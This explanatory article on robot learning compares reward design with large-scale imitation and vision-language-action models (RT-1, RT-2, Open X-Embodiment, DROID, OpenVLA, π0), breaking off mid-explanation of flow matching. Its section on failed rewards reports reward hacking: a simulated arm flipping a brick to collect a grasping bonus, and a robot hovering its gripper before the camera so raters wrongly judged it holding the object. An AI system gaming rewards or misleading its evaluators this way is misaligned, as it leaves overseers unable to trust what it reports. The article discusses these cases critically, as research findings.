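# Large-scale imitation and vision-language-action models as an alternative to reward design in robotics

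## Why is it hard to write a reward for a robot, and what does imitation use instead?

In robot learning, engineers train a program to control a robot from data instead of programming each movement by hand. The trained program, called a policy, takes in what the robot observes (camera images, joint angles, often a typed instruction) and outputs its next actions. Researchers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot makes attempts, a rule called the reward function scores them, and training shifts the policy towards behaviour that scores higher. In imitation learning, people do the task first, and training makes the policy reproduce what they did.

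From about 2022, much of the field turned to large-scale imitation, using pooled recordings from many robots. Researchers then trained vision-language-action models on those recordings, starting from models already trained on large collections of images and text. A practical reason for relying on imitation, according to *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), is that recording people as they operate a robot is usually simpler than engineering a reward for each task.

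### The reinforcement-learning objective

An episode is one attempt at a task, from a starting position until the robot finishes or time runs out. At each step $t$, typically a fraction of a second, the policy $\pi$ receives an observation $o_t$ and picks an action $a_t$, and the reward function assigns a number $r_t$. The sum of those numbers over the episode is the return. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, write as

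$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho_\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the record of one episode, $\rho_\pi$ is the distribution of episodes when $\pi$ controls the robot, and $T$ is the last step. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor slightly below 1, so early success counts for more.

The reward $r_t$ is the only term in this formula that describes the task. If an engineer wants a clean table but writes a reward that is slightly off, training will still maximise the reward as written. This is seldom a problem in video games, which come with a score, but kitchen tasks have no built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no obvious reward function, and notes that any such function has to work from the robot's own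 sensors.

### Sensing whether the task is done

In grasping, a robot can sense success reasonably well. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) trained seven robot arms at Google to pick objects out of a bin, using about 580,000 practice grasps collected over some 800 robot-hours. The reward was 1 if the gripper held an object above a set height at the end of the episode and 0 otherwise, with a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end to encourage speed.

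A program, rather than a person, scored each grasp by comparing two photographs of the bin. The camera took the first after the arm had moved out of view, and the second after the arm had opened its gripper over the bin. If enough pixels differed, something had fallen out of the gripper, and the program recorded a success. After the policy made a further 28,000 grasps while it trained, it succeeded in 96 per cent of attempts on objects not used in training.

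Even this reward needed care. The program marked 28 evaluation grasps as failures, but three had succeeded, and the team suspected that the picture comparison missed small objects. Adding the time penalty raised success from 53 to 63 per cent in one comparison on the real robots, where the policy was trained on a fixed set of past grasps and used only camera images as input. Lowering the discount factor, another way to encourage speed, cut success to 28 per cent. A robot moving at random almost never picks anything up, so the team had to start data collection with a scripted routine that worked 15 to 30 per cent of the time.

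The photograph trick works because grasping has a side effect that a cheap sensor can detect. Folding a shirt has no comparable side effect. A folded shirt weighs the same as a crumpled one, both change the picture, and what counts as folded depends on the garment and the person putting it away. When Amin and colleagues used reinforcement learning on laundry, they labelled each episode with its outcome and derived the reward from those labels. Automatic checks for such tasks tend to be makeshift. Gumbsch and colleagues call them fragile and give the example of a program that tracks coloured pixels in part of an image to decide whether an object has reached its place.

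Much of this difficulty is easy to miss in simulation. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a task in which two simulated hands stack two blocks. The reward is based on the distances between each hand and its block and between the blocks and their targets. The simulator provides the exact coordinates needed to compute these distances, but on a real table, someone has to install equipment to measure them.

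### Two rewards that went wrong

Good sensors don't help if the reward measures the wrong thing. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. They first gave a reward of 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else, but training made no progress because random movement hardly ever stacks two bricks. They then added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick and 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table.

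The 3 cm test was a stand-in for grasping. In its table of rewards, the team explains that the brick can only be that high if the arm is holding it. But in one version, the program measured the height from the wrong point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised that point and earned the grasping reward without any grasping.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) made the case well known. It described the arm as rewarded for the height of the brick's underside, which suggests that higher was better. A reply in the comments under the LessWrong copy corrects this, explaining that the arm received a fixed bonus once the underside passed 3 cm. A reader had asked why the arm did not put the upturned brick on top of the other one, and the fixed bonus explains this too, since stacking would have been harder and brought the same reward.

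Popov and colleagues saw other failures on the same task. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In another, it never let go of the brick, because doing so would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. They did get policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials. When they started practice episodes part-way through successful attempts by an already trained controller, a reward for the finished stack alone was enough, and they noted that a human demonstrator could supply such starting points instead. For a simulated hand with many joints, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (2017) also found that reinforcement learning could solve its four tasks, but only with "significant manual effort in reward shaping".

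OpenAI and DeepMind tested a way to learn a reward function from human judgements instead of writing a formula. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and pick the better one. A program fits a reward function to those choices, and reinforcement learning then maximises the fitted reward. The method suits behaviour that people can recognise more easily than define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, multiplying backward rotation by a weighted sum of height and two other terms. They reported that the resulting flip was a lot less elegant.

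The same method failed on a grasping task. The robot placed its gripper between the camera and the object, so it looked to the raters as if it was holding the object when it was not. The raters were judging success from a view that didn't show depth. OpenAI fixed this particular problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help them judge distance.

Both cases are examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. Krakovna and colleagues argue that better algorithms make the problem more pressing, because a strong optimiser may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would miss. This is a reason to doubt that progress in reinforcement learning alone will remove the need for careful reward design.

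### Behaviour cloning and teleoperation

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, has no $r_t$ at all. It needs a dataset $D$ of demonstrations, cut up into pairs: what the robot observed at some moment, and what action the person chose. A policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible action, given the observation $o$ and the instruction $\ell$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

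$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(o,a)\in D}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)$$

This loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the action the person took. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width around a predicted motion, minimising the loss means minimising the squared difference between the predicted and recorded motions. This is supervised learning, as used to train image classifiers, and the robot does not need to run during training.

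$L$ has no term for success. It also averages over episodes that people produced, whereas $J$ averages over episodes that the policy itself produces. Once a cloned policy controls the robot, its small errors can therefore lead it into situations that no demonstration covers. Amin and colleagues add that a policy trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrations.

The demonstrations usually come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The equipment can be very simple. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a keyboard to control a single arm at ten control steps a second, and recorded 100 episodes. Other laboratories use virtual-reality controllers, or a second "leader" arm that the operator moves by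 hand and the robot's arm copies.

In an older technique, the teacher holds the robot and guides it through the motion. Popov and colleagues noted that human demonstrations may lack the commands that would have produced the movement, which is a drawback when training policies that control the motors directly. Teleoperation records those commands, so each training pair has both an observation and an action. The demonstrations can still be poor, however. Only about 60 per cent of the keyboard episodes that Luu and colleagues recorded succeeded, and behaviour cloning copies failed episodes as faithfully as good ones unless someone removes them.

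Two related methods also learn from people, but they usually still produce a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning takes demonstrations and infers a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour close to optimal. Preference learning, the method behind the false grasp, normally fits a reward function to people's comparisons, although Luu and colleagues use a newer variant that trains the policy directly on the comparisons.

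### An example: the cup and the saucer

Take the instruction "put the cup on the saucer", with a cup 8 cm tall and an episode of 150 steps. A reward in the style of the brick-stacking one might be

$$r_t = 0.25\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_t\ge 3\text{ cm}] \;+\; 1\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert x_t-g\rVert\le 1\text{ cm}]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 if it does not. The cup's centre is at $x_t$ and has risen by $z_t$ since the start. The goal $g$ is a point 4 cm above the middle of the saucer, where the centre of a standing cup would be, and the episode ends when the cup reaches it. It looks reasonable: a little for lifting the cup, more for putting it in the right place.

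A policy that lifts the cup at step 20 and sets it on the saucer at step 40 earns a return of about 20 × 0.25 + 1 = 6. A policy that lifts the cup at step 20 and holds it until time runs out earns 130 × 0.25 = 32.5. Setting the cup down at the last step would raise that to about 33, because the policy would lose a little of the lifting bonus but gain the final 1. Either way, stalling earns a return over five times as high as doing the task promptly.

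An engineer can repair that by giving the lifting bonus only once per episode. The repaired reward is still the same for an upright cup and an upside-down one, because the centre of an 8 cm cup is 4 cm high either way. Training might never lead the robot to turn an upright cup over, since that takes extra work, but a cup that starts upside down on a draining board will probably end up upside down on the saucer. The engineer can fix this by adding a term for orientation. The reward then needs a term for letting go, since the robot can otherwise meet its conditions while still holding the cup in the right spot, and perhaps one for speed if the saucer is china. The whole reward assumes that the robot can locate the cup and saucer to within a centimetre.

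For the imitation version, an operator puts the cup on the saucer 50 times by remote control, moving both objects between episodes. At ten commands a second and 15 seconds an episode, that makes 7,500 pairs of observation and action. In all 50 episodes the cup ends upright, the gripper opens and the arm backs away, though nobody listed those conditions. The operator probably also slows down just above the saucer, and the data includes that too. There is no score for the robot to collect by holding the cup in the air until time runs out, and training gives that behaviour low probability because the operator never did it.

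Fifty recordings still leave much about the task ambiguous. If the handle pointed to the right in every one, the data fit "the handle must point right" just as well as "the handle does not matter". The loss also weights all 7,500 steps equally. A 5 mm deviation from the operator's motion in open air adds as much to the loss as a 5 mm deviation at the edge of the saucer, where it may determine whether the cup stands or tips over.

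Kalashnikov and colleagues made a related argument for rewards. They compared their system with an earlier supervised method that learned to predict whether a grasp would succeed and did not copy people. They argued that this method weighted all its data equally, whereas a reward concentrates learning on the few decisions that determine the outcome, such as when to close the gripper. With 60 simulated robots collecting data, their system reached 95 per cent success and the supervised method reached 55 per cent.

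## How did robot learning move from rewards to pooled demonstrations?

In 2018, Kalashnikov and colleagues used a reward for grasping that could only detect whether something had fallen back into a bin. A robot that also wiped tables and opened drawers would have needed a new success test for each task. Over the next five years, researchers at Google, and then at universities around the world, recorded people doing many tasks and trained a single policy on all the recordings.

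### BC-Z and RT-1

Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) tried this at Google in *BC-Z*, with 100 tasks such as wiping a tray or putting a bottle in a bowl. Seven operators used virtual-reality controllers to drive 12 robots and recorded 25,877 episodes, about 125 hours of robot time. In just over half of the episodes, the latest version of the policy attempted the task, and the operator took over when it was about to go wrong.

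The best evidence for pooling came from one task, putting a bottle in a ceramic bowl. A policy trained only on the 1,000 demonstrations of that task succeeded in 5 per cent of attempts, while one trained on the whole dataset succeeded in 52 per cent. The team thought that variation among robots and among operators made the data for a single task hard to learn from.

The paper is better known for its results on tasks with no robot demonstrations. Jang and colleagues report 44 per cent success on 24 such tasks, but that average excludes the tasks on which the policy never succeeded. Over all the held-out tasks, success averaged 38 per cent with one distracting object on the table and 32 per cent with four or five. The policy most often failed in the last centimetre, when the gripper did not close, did not let go, or released the object just beside its target.

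*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) used about five times as much data. Over 17 months, Google staff recorded about 130,000 episodes on 13 robots in office kitchens and mock-ups of them, covering just over 700 instructions. The trained policy carried out 97 per cent of the instructions it had seen in training and 76 per cent of 21 new ones. The new instructions recombined familiar verbs and objects. For example, a test might ask the robot to pick up an apple when the training data had apples only in other tasks. Brohan and colleagues list as a limitation that RT-1 could not produce a kind of motion that nobody had demonstrated. Success fell to 59 per cent in unfamiliar kitchens or with a patterned tablecloth.

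The improvement came only partly from more data. When the team trained the BC-Z network on the RT-1 data, its success rate was 72 per cent on seen instructions but only 19 per cent on new ones.

The team also shrank the dataset in two ways to test whether the amount of data or its variety mattered more. Keeping at most 200 episodes per task removed 49 per cent of the data but none of the tasks. Dropping the quarter of tasks with the fewest episodes removed only 3 per cent of the data. The average score on new instructions, distracting objects and new backgrounds fell by a similar amount in both cases, from 73 per cent to 50 per cent with the first cut and 54 per cent with the second. Brohan and colleagues concluded that variety matters more than quantity. That fits these tests of generalisation, but on instructions from the training set, the success rate was lower after losing half the data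 (71 per cent) than after losing a quarter of the tasks (86 per cent).

In another experiment, the team trained RT-1 to also copy 209,000 successful grasps from QT-Opt, the 2018 grasping project, which used a different make of robot arm. A reinforcement-learning policy had produced those grasps. The success rate of Google's kitchen robot rose from 22 to 39 per cent on bin-picking and fell by only two points on its usual tasks. Training on the QT-Opt grasps alone gave 0 per cent on bin-picking, so RT-1 also needed data from the kitchen robot itself. RT-1's training used the QT-Opt reward only to select which episodes to copy.

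### Why laboratories could merge their demonstrations

By then, many laboratories had their own robot data, and most collections covered a single type of robot. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 of these datasets from 34 laboratories, in a collaboration involving 21 institutions. The pooled dataset has over a million episodes from 22 embodiments, meaning robot bodies with their own joints, grippers and cameras.

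Pooling reward functions like this would have been much harder. The QT-Opt reward requires a bin and a camera with a clear view of it, and DeepMind's brick-stacking reward requires the position of each brick. Rewards from different laboratories also have no common scale. If one laboratory gives 0.125 for reaching a brick and another gives 1 for lifting an object out of a bin, a learning system cannot learn from the sum which behaviour people prefer.

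A demonstration consists only of observations, an instruction and the operator's commands. Any laboratory that teleoperates a robot can record these, even if no sensor can detect whether the task succeeded. If the instruction is missing, someone can watch the video and write one. The laboratories therefore did not have to agree on what counts as a good wipe or a tidy fold before combining their data.

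O'Neill and colleagues first converted every dataset to a common file format, RLDS (Reinforcement Learning Datasets), which can store different kinds of robot command and data from different numbers of cameras.

The team next made the actions roughly comparable. For training, they chose one camera view from each dataset and turned each action into seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. They rescaled these numbers separately for each dataset and divided each range into 256 steps, so that the policy could choose among a fixed set of values. To control a particular robot, a program reverses the rescaling for that robot.

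This alignment is coarse. Suppose one robot's recorded movements range up to 2 cm per step and another's up to 10 cm. An output halfway up the range then means 1 cm on the first robot and 5 cm on the second. The team also left each dataset's axes as they were, and some datasets record target positions while others record velocities. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different motions on two robots, and the policy has to rely mainly on the camera images to tell the robots apart.

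Finally, someone has to decide how much each dataset counts. With datasets $D_1, D_2, \ldots$ and mixture weights $w_k$ that add up to 1, the behaviour-cloning loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(o,\ell,a)\in D_k}\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of training examples that come from dataset $k$. Suppose a laboratory has 50 demonstrations of its own task and adds a public dataset of 76,000 episodes of similar length. If it weights the datasets by size, its own task supplies about one training example in 1,500. If it gives each dataset a weight of one half, its own task supplies every second example. The weights are a design decision about which behaviour matters, so pooling does not get rid of such decisions altogether.

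### The RT-1-X and RT-2-X experiments

O'Neill and colleagues used the pooled data to train two policies, RT-1-X and RT-2-X. RT-1-X uses the RT-1 network, which has 35 million parameters. RT-2-X has 55 billion parameters and starts from a model already trained on images and text from the web. Its training alternates between web data and robot data in roughly equal parts. Both learned from nine of the 22 embodiments, because the rest of the data arrived after the experiments. The team ran 3,600 trials on six robots.

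RT-1-X did better on four of five small datasets than the methods that the datasets' creators had developed for them. Its average success rate across the five was 50 per cent higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 40 to 60 per cent. An RT-1 network trained on each dataset alone did no better on average than the creators' methods, which suggests that the extra data made the difference rather than the network.

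On two large datasets, the small network did not benefit. One was the RT-1 data and the other was Bridge, a collection recorded on a low-cost arm called the WidowX, which the team tested at two universities. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Test | Dataset creators' method | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge tasks at Stanford | 13 | 40 | 27 | 50 |
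| Bridge tasks at Berkeley | 13 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Google robot, six skills | – | 92 | 73 | 91 |

The small network did worse when trained on pooled data than on one dataset, by 19 points on the Google robot. O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, meaning the network was too small to absorb so much varied data. They state that RT-1-X did worse than the dataset creators' method, but their figures show it doing better on Bridge. Their claim that RT-2-X beats the alternatives is generous, since it clearly won only one of the three tests and roughly tied the other two. Comparing RT-2-X with RT-1 also doesn't separate the effect of pooled robot data from the effects of a much larger network and web training.

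A better test of pooling compares RT-2-X with RT-2, a model of the same size trained only on web data and Google's own robot data. The team gave the Google robot tasks with objects and skills found in the Bridge data but not in Google's. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3 per cent of attempts and RT-2-X in 75.8 per cent. RT-2-X retrained without the Bridge data succeeded in 42.8 per cent. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on demonstrations from a different robot, which is strong evidence that skills can transfer between robot bodies.

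RT-2-X did no better than RT-2 on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, scoring 61 per cent to RT-2's 62 per cent. The paper's claim of roughly threefold better generalisation comes only from the test of skills learned from other robots' data. The team also did not test the policies on robots absent from the training data.

### DROID and the reward field

In *DROID*, Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues (2024) counted about 1.4 million episodes in Open X-Embodiment but only 311 scenes. Moving the robot to another part of a kitchen counts as a new scene, but rearranging the objects on a table does not. To collect a more varied dataset, 50 people at 13 institutions spent a year moving identical robot arms on wheeled desks through 52 buildings. They recorded 76,000 successful episodes, totaling 350 hours, in 564 scenes.

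To test the data, the team collected 50 to 150 demonstrations for each of six tasks, including cooking lentils and closing a waffle maker. They trained policies on those demonstrations alone or on an equal mixture with either DROID or Open X-Embodiment. The DROID mixture beat the next best option by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 when the team changed the scene, for example by adding distracting objects. Each policy had only ten attempts per task and condition, so the result for any one task is uncertain.

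The researchers also compared two subsets of 7,362 episodes each, one from 20 scenes and one drawn at random from the whole dataset. Policies trained with the more varied random subset did better in changed conditions. This supports RT-1's earlier finding about variety, though RT-1 varied the tasks rather than the scenes.

The RLDS format, which DROID uses, has a field for a reward at every step, but there is little to put in it for demonstrations. Brohan and colleagues define the reward as 1 at the end of an episode if the robot carried out the instruction and 0 otherwise, and assume that every demonstration in their training set received a 1. Because this reward is the same for every demonstration, it cannot distinguish good behaviour from bad, and behaviour cloning does not use it anyway.

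Where a dataset does separate successes from failures, the operator often makes the judgement. In BC-Z, the operator pressed one button to mark a success and another to stop the recording and mark a failure. Khazatsky and colleagues recorded the operator's judgement with each episode. They released about 16,000 episodes marked unsuccessful but did not count them in the dataset's stated size or use them for training.

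A simulator can fill the reward slot with a more informative value because it stores the position of every object. *A Tutorial Note on Collecting Simulated Data for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) shows an episode in which a scripted controller stacks blocks into a pyramid. The first of its seven reward entries is 0, and the other six are 0.167 each, one for each sixth of the task completed.

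### From 350 hours to 100,000

Companies soon collected far more data than university laboratories could, though the figures below are self-reported. Physical Intelligence trained π0, its 2024 model, on roughly 10,000 hours of robot data. Generalist AI, a robotics company, said in November 2025 that the dataset for its GEN-0 model contained about 270,000 hours. The electronics company Xiaomi reported over 100,000 hours in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

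People recorded Xiaomi's 100,000 hours without robots, by doing tasks in homes, offices, shops and factories with hand-held grippers that tracked their movements while cameras filmed from a first-person view. The gripper's path replaces the robot command, so each recording still supplies an observation and an action. Xiaomi argues that teleoperation is slow and costly because each operator needs a robot. Khazatsky and colleagues caution, however, that hand-held tools restrict the camera views and that motions recorded this way may suit a human arm better than a robot arm.

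Writing instructions for so much data by hand was impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into equal-length segments and used a vision-language model to describe how the grippers and objects moved in each one. This took about two weeks. A second training stage adapted the model to robot bodies and ordinary commands, using about 10,000 hours of other data, including more than 7,200 hours from the company's own robots. The company's robot recordings supplied 85 per cent of the examples in that stage, so the hand-held data added to robot demonstrations without replacing them.

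Xiaomi also aligned the actions more tightly than O'Neill and colleagues had. It expressed each arm action as the gripper's target pose relative to its current one:

$$a_{t+i}=T_t^{-1}\,\hat{T}_{t+i}$$

Here $T_t$ is the gripper's current position and orientation, and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ is the target $i$ steps later. The team aligned the gripper's axes across all the data, so moving forward gives similar numbers on every device. If a robot lacks some part, such as a moving base, the loss ignores the corresponding numbers.

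Ordinary first-person video of people using their hands would be even cheaper to collect, because it requires no special grippers. But it contains no recorded robot actions, so researchers have to either estimate how the hands moved and convert that into motions a robot can make, or train the model to represent human and robot behaviour in a similar way. Either approach can introduce errors that teleoperation avoids.

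Jang and colleagues had used human video in a simpler way. They collected 18,726 clips of people doing the training tasks in homes and offices, and used them to train a policy that takes a video instead of a typed instruction. On tasks with no robot demonstrations, this policy succeeded 4 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for typed instructions under the same conditions.

### What more data buys

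Xiaomi ran the most detailed test of scale among these projects, using its own robots. Because computing power was limited, the test used only about 20,000 of the full 100,000 hours of hand-held data. The company trained versions of a five-billion-parameter model on different fractions of those 20,000 hours, put each version through the same second stage, and tested it on four household tasks in rooms it had not seen.

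A version that skipped the first stage succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts, although its second stage also included some hand-held data. First-stage training on about 2,500 hours, an eighth of the data, raised this to 53 per cent, and training on all 20,000 hours raised it to 75 per cent. Xiaomi sees no sign of saturation, since the last doubling of the data still added six points, but each further gain takes more data. The first 2,500 hours added more than the next 17,500. Success also rose with model size, from 61 per cent for the smallest of three models to 79 per cent for the largest.

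New tasks still needed new demonstrations. Xiaomi chose four tasks that were missing from its own robot data, including refilling a printer and loading laundry, and trained the model further on 36 hours of recordings in total. Over ten attempts per task, the model succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model that Xiaomi trained on the same recordings.

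Success rates are much lower on RoboDojo, a demanding shared benchmark. *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (2026) lists real-robot rates of 17.06 per cent for π0.5 and 1.76 per cent for π0. It also found no clear link between model size and ranking in the simulated part. The tasks differ from Xiaomi's, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they are a reason not to read Xiaomi's 75 per cent as a general level of ability.

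The number of hours in a dataset is also a poor guide to its variety. For an earlier model, described in *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), Xiaomi recorded 338 hours of people taking Lego apart and 400 hours of towel folding by remote control. Together, these two tasks take up more than twice as many hours as the entire DROID dataset.

Most skills in Open X-Embodiment are some form of picking things up and putting them down, and most of its episodes come from a few large datasets from two types of robot. The RT-1 instructions are similarly skewed, with 721 of the 744 about picking up, moving or placing something and only six about opening or closing a drawer. Khazatsky and colleagues tried to prevent this skew in DROID by having a program choose at random from the tasks possible in each scene, so that operators would not keep recording the easy ones.

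## How does a vision-language-action model turn an instruction into movement?

Pooled demonstrations cover only the objects and instructions that someone chose to record. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and writes text, has much wider knowledge from training on huge collections of captioned images from the web. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a vision-language model trained further on demonstrations to output robot actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced the term.

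### How RT-2 writes a movement as text

At each step, RT-2 receives a camera image and the question of what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. It outputs eight whole numbers. The first is a command for ending the episode, and the other seven describe the gripper's motion and opening, much as in the pooled Open X-Embodiment data.

Apart from the end command, these quantities are continuous, so the team divided the range of each into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. A value $a$ in a range from $a_{\min}$ to $a_{\max}$ falls into bin

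$$b=\left\lfloor 256\,\frac{a-a_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the arm should move 2 cm forward and 1 cm down while turning 10 degrees about the vertical axis, with the gripper half open. With some plausible ranges, the conversion is:

| Quantity | Value | Assumed range | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| End command | carry on | – | 1 |
| Forward | 2 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 179 |
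| Sideways | 0 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 128 |
| Up | −1 cm | −5 to 5 cm | 102 |
| Tilt about the first horizontal axis | 0° | −30 to 30° | 128 |
| Tilt about the second horizontal axis | 0° | −30 to 30° | 128 |
| Turn about the vertical axis | 10° | −30 to 30° | 170 |
| Gripper opening | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 128 |

RT-2 would therefore output "1 179 128 102 128 128 170 128". A program converts each number to the midpoint of its bin and sends the result to the arm. Each position bin is 0.39 mm wide, so the arm moves 2.01 cm forward instead of 2 cm.

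Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. RT-2 has two versions, one built on the existing model PaLI-X and the other on PaLM-E. PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so RT-2 uses those tokens to represent the bins. PaLM-E did not, so RT-2 uses its 256 least-used tokens instead. While controlling a robot, RT-2 can output only valid action tokens, not sentences.

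Training uses the same next-token prediction as ordinary language models. If $b_1,\ldots,b_8$ are the numbers for the operator's recorded action $a$, the model learns to increase

$$\log \pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell)=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\log p_\theta(b_j\mid b_1,\ldots,b_{j-1},o,\ell)$$

where $o$ is the image, $\ell$ is the instruction and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each number after seeing the earlier ones. This is behaviour cloning with the action spelled out one number at a time. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin. If the operator's action was in bin 179, a wrong guess of 178 costs as much as a wrong guess of 20, and the model has to learn from the data that neighbouring bins mean similar movements.

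The robot data for RT-2 were the RT-1 demonstrations from Google's office kitchens. Brohan and colleagues mixed them with the base models' original web training data so that RT-2 would retain what those models had learned about images and language. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for the PaLI-X version and two thirds for the PaLM-E version.

### What web training added to RT-2

The team ran about 6,000 trials and compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller network trained on the same robot data without a vision-language model. The success rates, in per cent, were:

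| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 from PaLI-X (55 billion parameters) | RT-2 from PaLM-E (12 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions seen in training | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| Unseen objects, easier set | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| Unseen objects, harder set | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| All unseen objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32 | 62 | 62 |
| Symbols, reasoning and recognising people | 17 | 60 | 40 |

Web training made no difference on familiar instructions but roughly doubled success in unfamiliar conditions. The last row covers abilities absent from the robot data, such as moving an apple to a cup of the same colour or following instructions in Spanish or German.

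In the best-known example, the robot had to move a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, recalled this as the moment the approach "clicked" for the team, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. In the celebrity tests, each version of RT-2 attempted three instructions five times each. The PaLI-X version succeeded in eight of its 15 attempts (53 per cent) and the PaLM-E version in five (33 per cent). These results show that the ability exists, but 15 attempts are too few to show much about how reliable it is.

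Most of the benefit came from starting with a web-trained model. A five-billion-parameter version trained from scratch averaged 9 per cent success in unfamiliar conditions. Starting from the web-trained model raised this to 42 per cent, and also keeping web data in the training mixture raised it only to 44. Keeping the web data helped the 55-billion-parameter version more, raising success from 52 to 63 per cent.

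Web data can teach a model which photograph shows Taylor Swift, but it contains no motor commands for a robot arm, so it gave RT-2 no new motions. Moving a can to her photograph takes the same arm movements as moving it to an apple, which operators had demonstrated many times. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2 did poorly at picking things up by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding one. A smaller version, trained to push blocks around a table, correctly went to a pen when asked, but the pen rolled off the table.

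### OpenVLA

Google did not release RT-2 for others to use. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open alternative from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions. The model has seven billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment. Across 29 tasks, its success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of the much larger RT-2-X.

OpenVLA also writes actions as tokens, but its bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the recorded values, while RT-2's run from the smallest value to the largest. Under RT-2's scheme, if the data behind the example above included sudden jerks of 50 cm in each direction, every position bin would be 3.9 mm wide instead of 0.39 mm. OpenVLA's narrower range prevents a few extreme movements from making all the others less precise.

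Speed remained a problem. OpenVLA produces about six actions a second on a consumer graphics card, and the largest RT-2 model produced one to three on Google's cloud computers. That is fast enough to move a can but slow for handling cloth. A robot with two arms may need 14 numbers per action, so at 50 actions a second the model would have to generate 700 tokens, one after another, for each second of control.

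### The action expert and action chunks in π0

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, took a different approach at Physical Intelligence. Their model outputs continuous numbers instead of tokens and predicts many actions at once. It has two parts:

- The backbone is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with three billion parameters. It processes the instruction and two or three camera images.
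- The action expert is a smaller network with 300 million parameters, which the team trained from scratch. It takes in the robot's joint angles, draws on the backbone's processing of the images and text, and produces the movement.

The action expert outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions, which covers one second of movement at the model's top rate of 50 actions a second. Each action has 18 numbers, enough for the largest robot in the training data, which has two arms with grippers, a wheeled base and a torso that moves up and down. For smaller robots, the unused numbers are set to zero.

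### Why averaging two good demonstrations gives a bad action

Training a model with continuous outputs to minimise the squared difference from the operator's action fails when people do the same task in different ways.

Suppose a vase stands between the gripper and a cup. In half of the demonstrations, the operator steers 10 cm to the left of the vase, and in the other half 10 cm to the right. If the policy predicts a sideways movement $\hat a$, its average loss is

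$$\tfrac12(\hat a-10)^2+\tfrac12(\hat a+10)^2=\hat a^2+100$$

The loss is lowest at $\hat a=0$, which sends the gripper straight into the vase. Copying either demonstration exactly gives a loss of 200, twice the loss at $\hat a=0$. More data would not help, because the average of the two routes would still hit the vase.

RT-2's tokens avoid this problem because the model can give the "left" and "right" bins a probability of one half each and then pick one. To do the same with continuous numbers, Black and colleagues used flow matching in π0, a technique also used to generate images.

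### How flow matching works

Flow matching trains a network to turn random noise into a plausible action chunk in small steps. The training loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau,o,\ell)-(A-\epsilon)\right\rVert^2\right],\qquad A^\tau=\tau A+(1-\tau)\epsilon$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $A$ is the action chunk that the operator produced.
- $\epsilon$ is random noise with as many numbers as $A$, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
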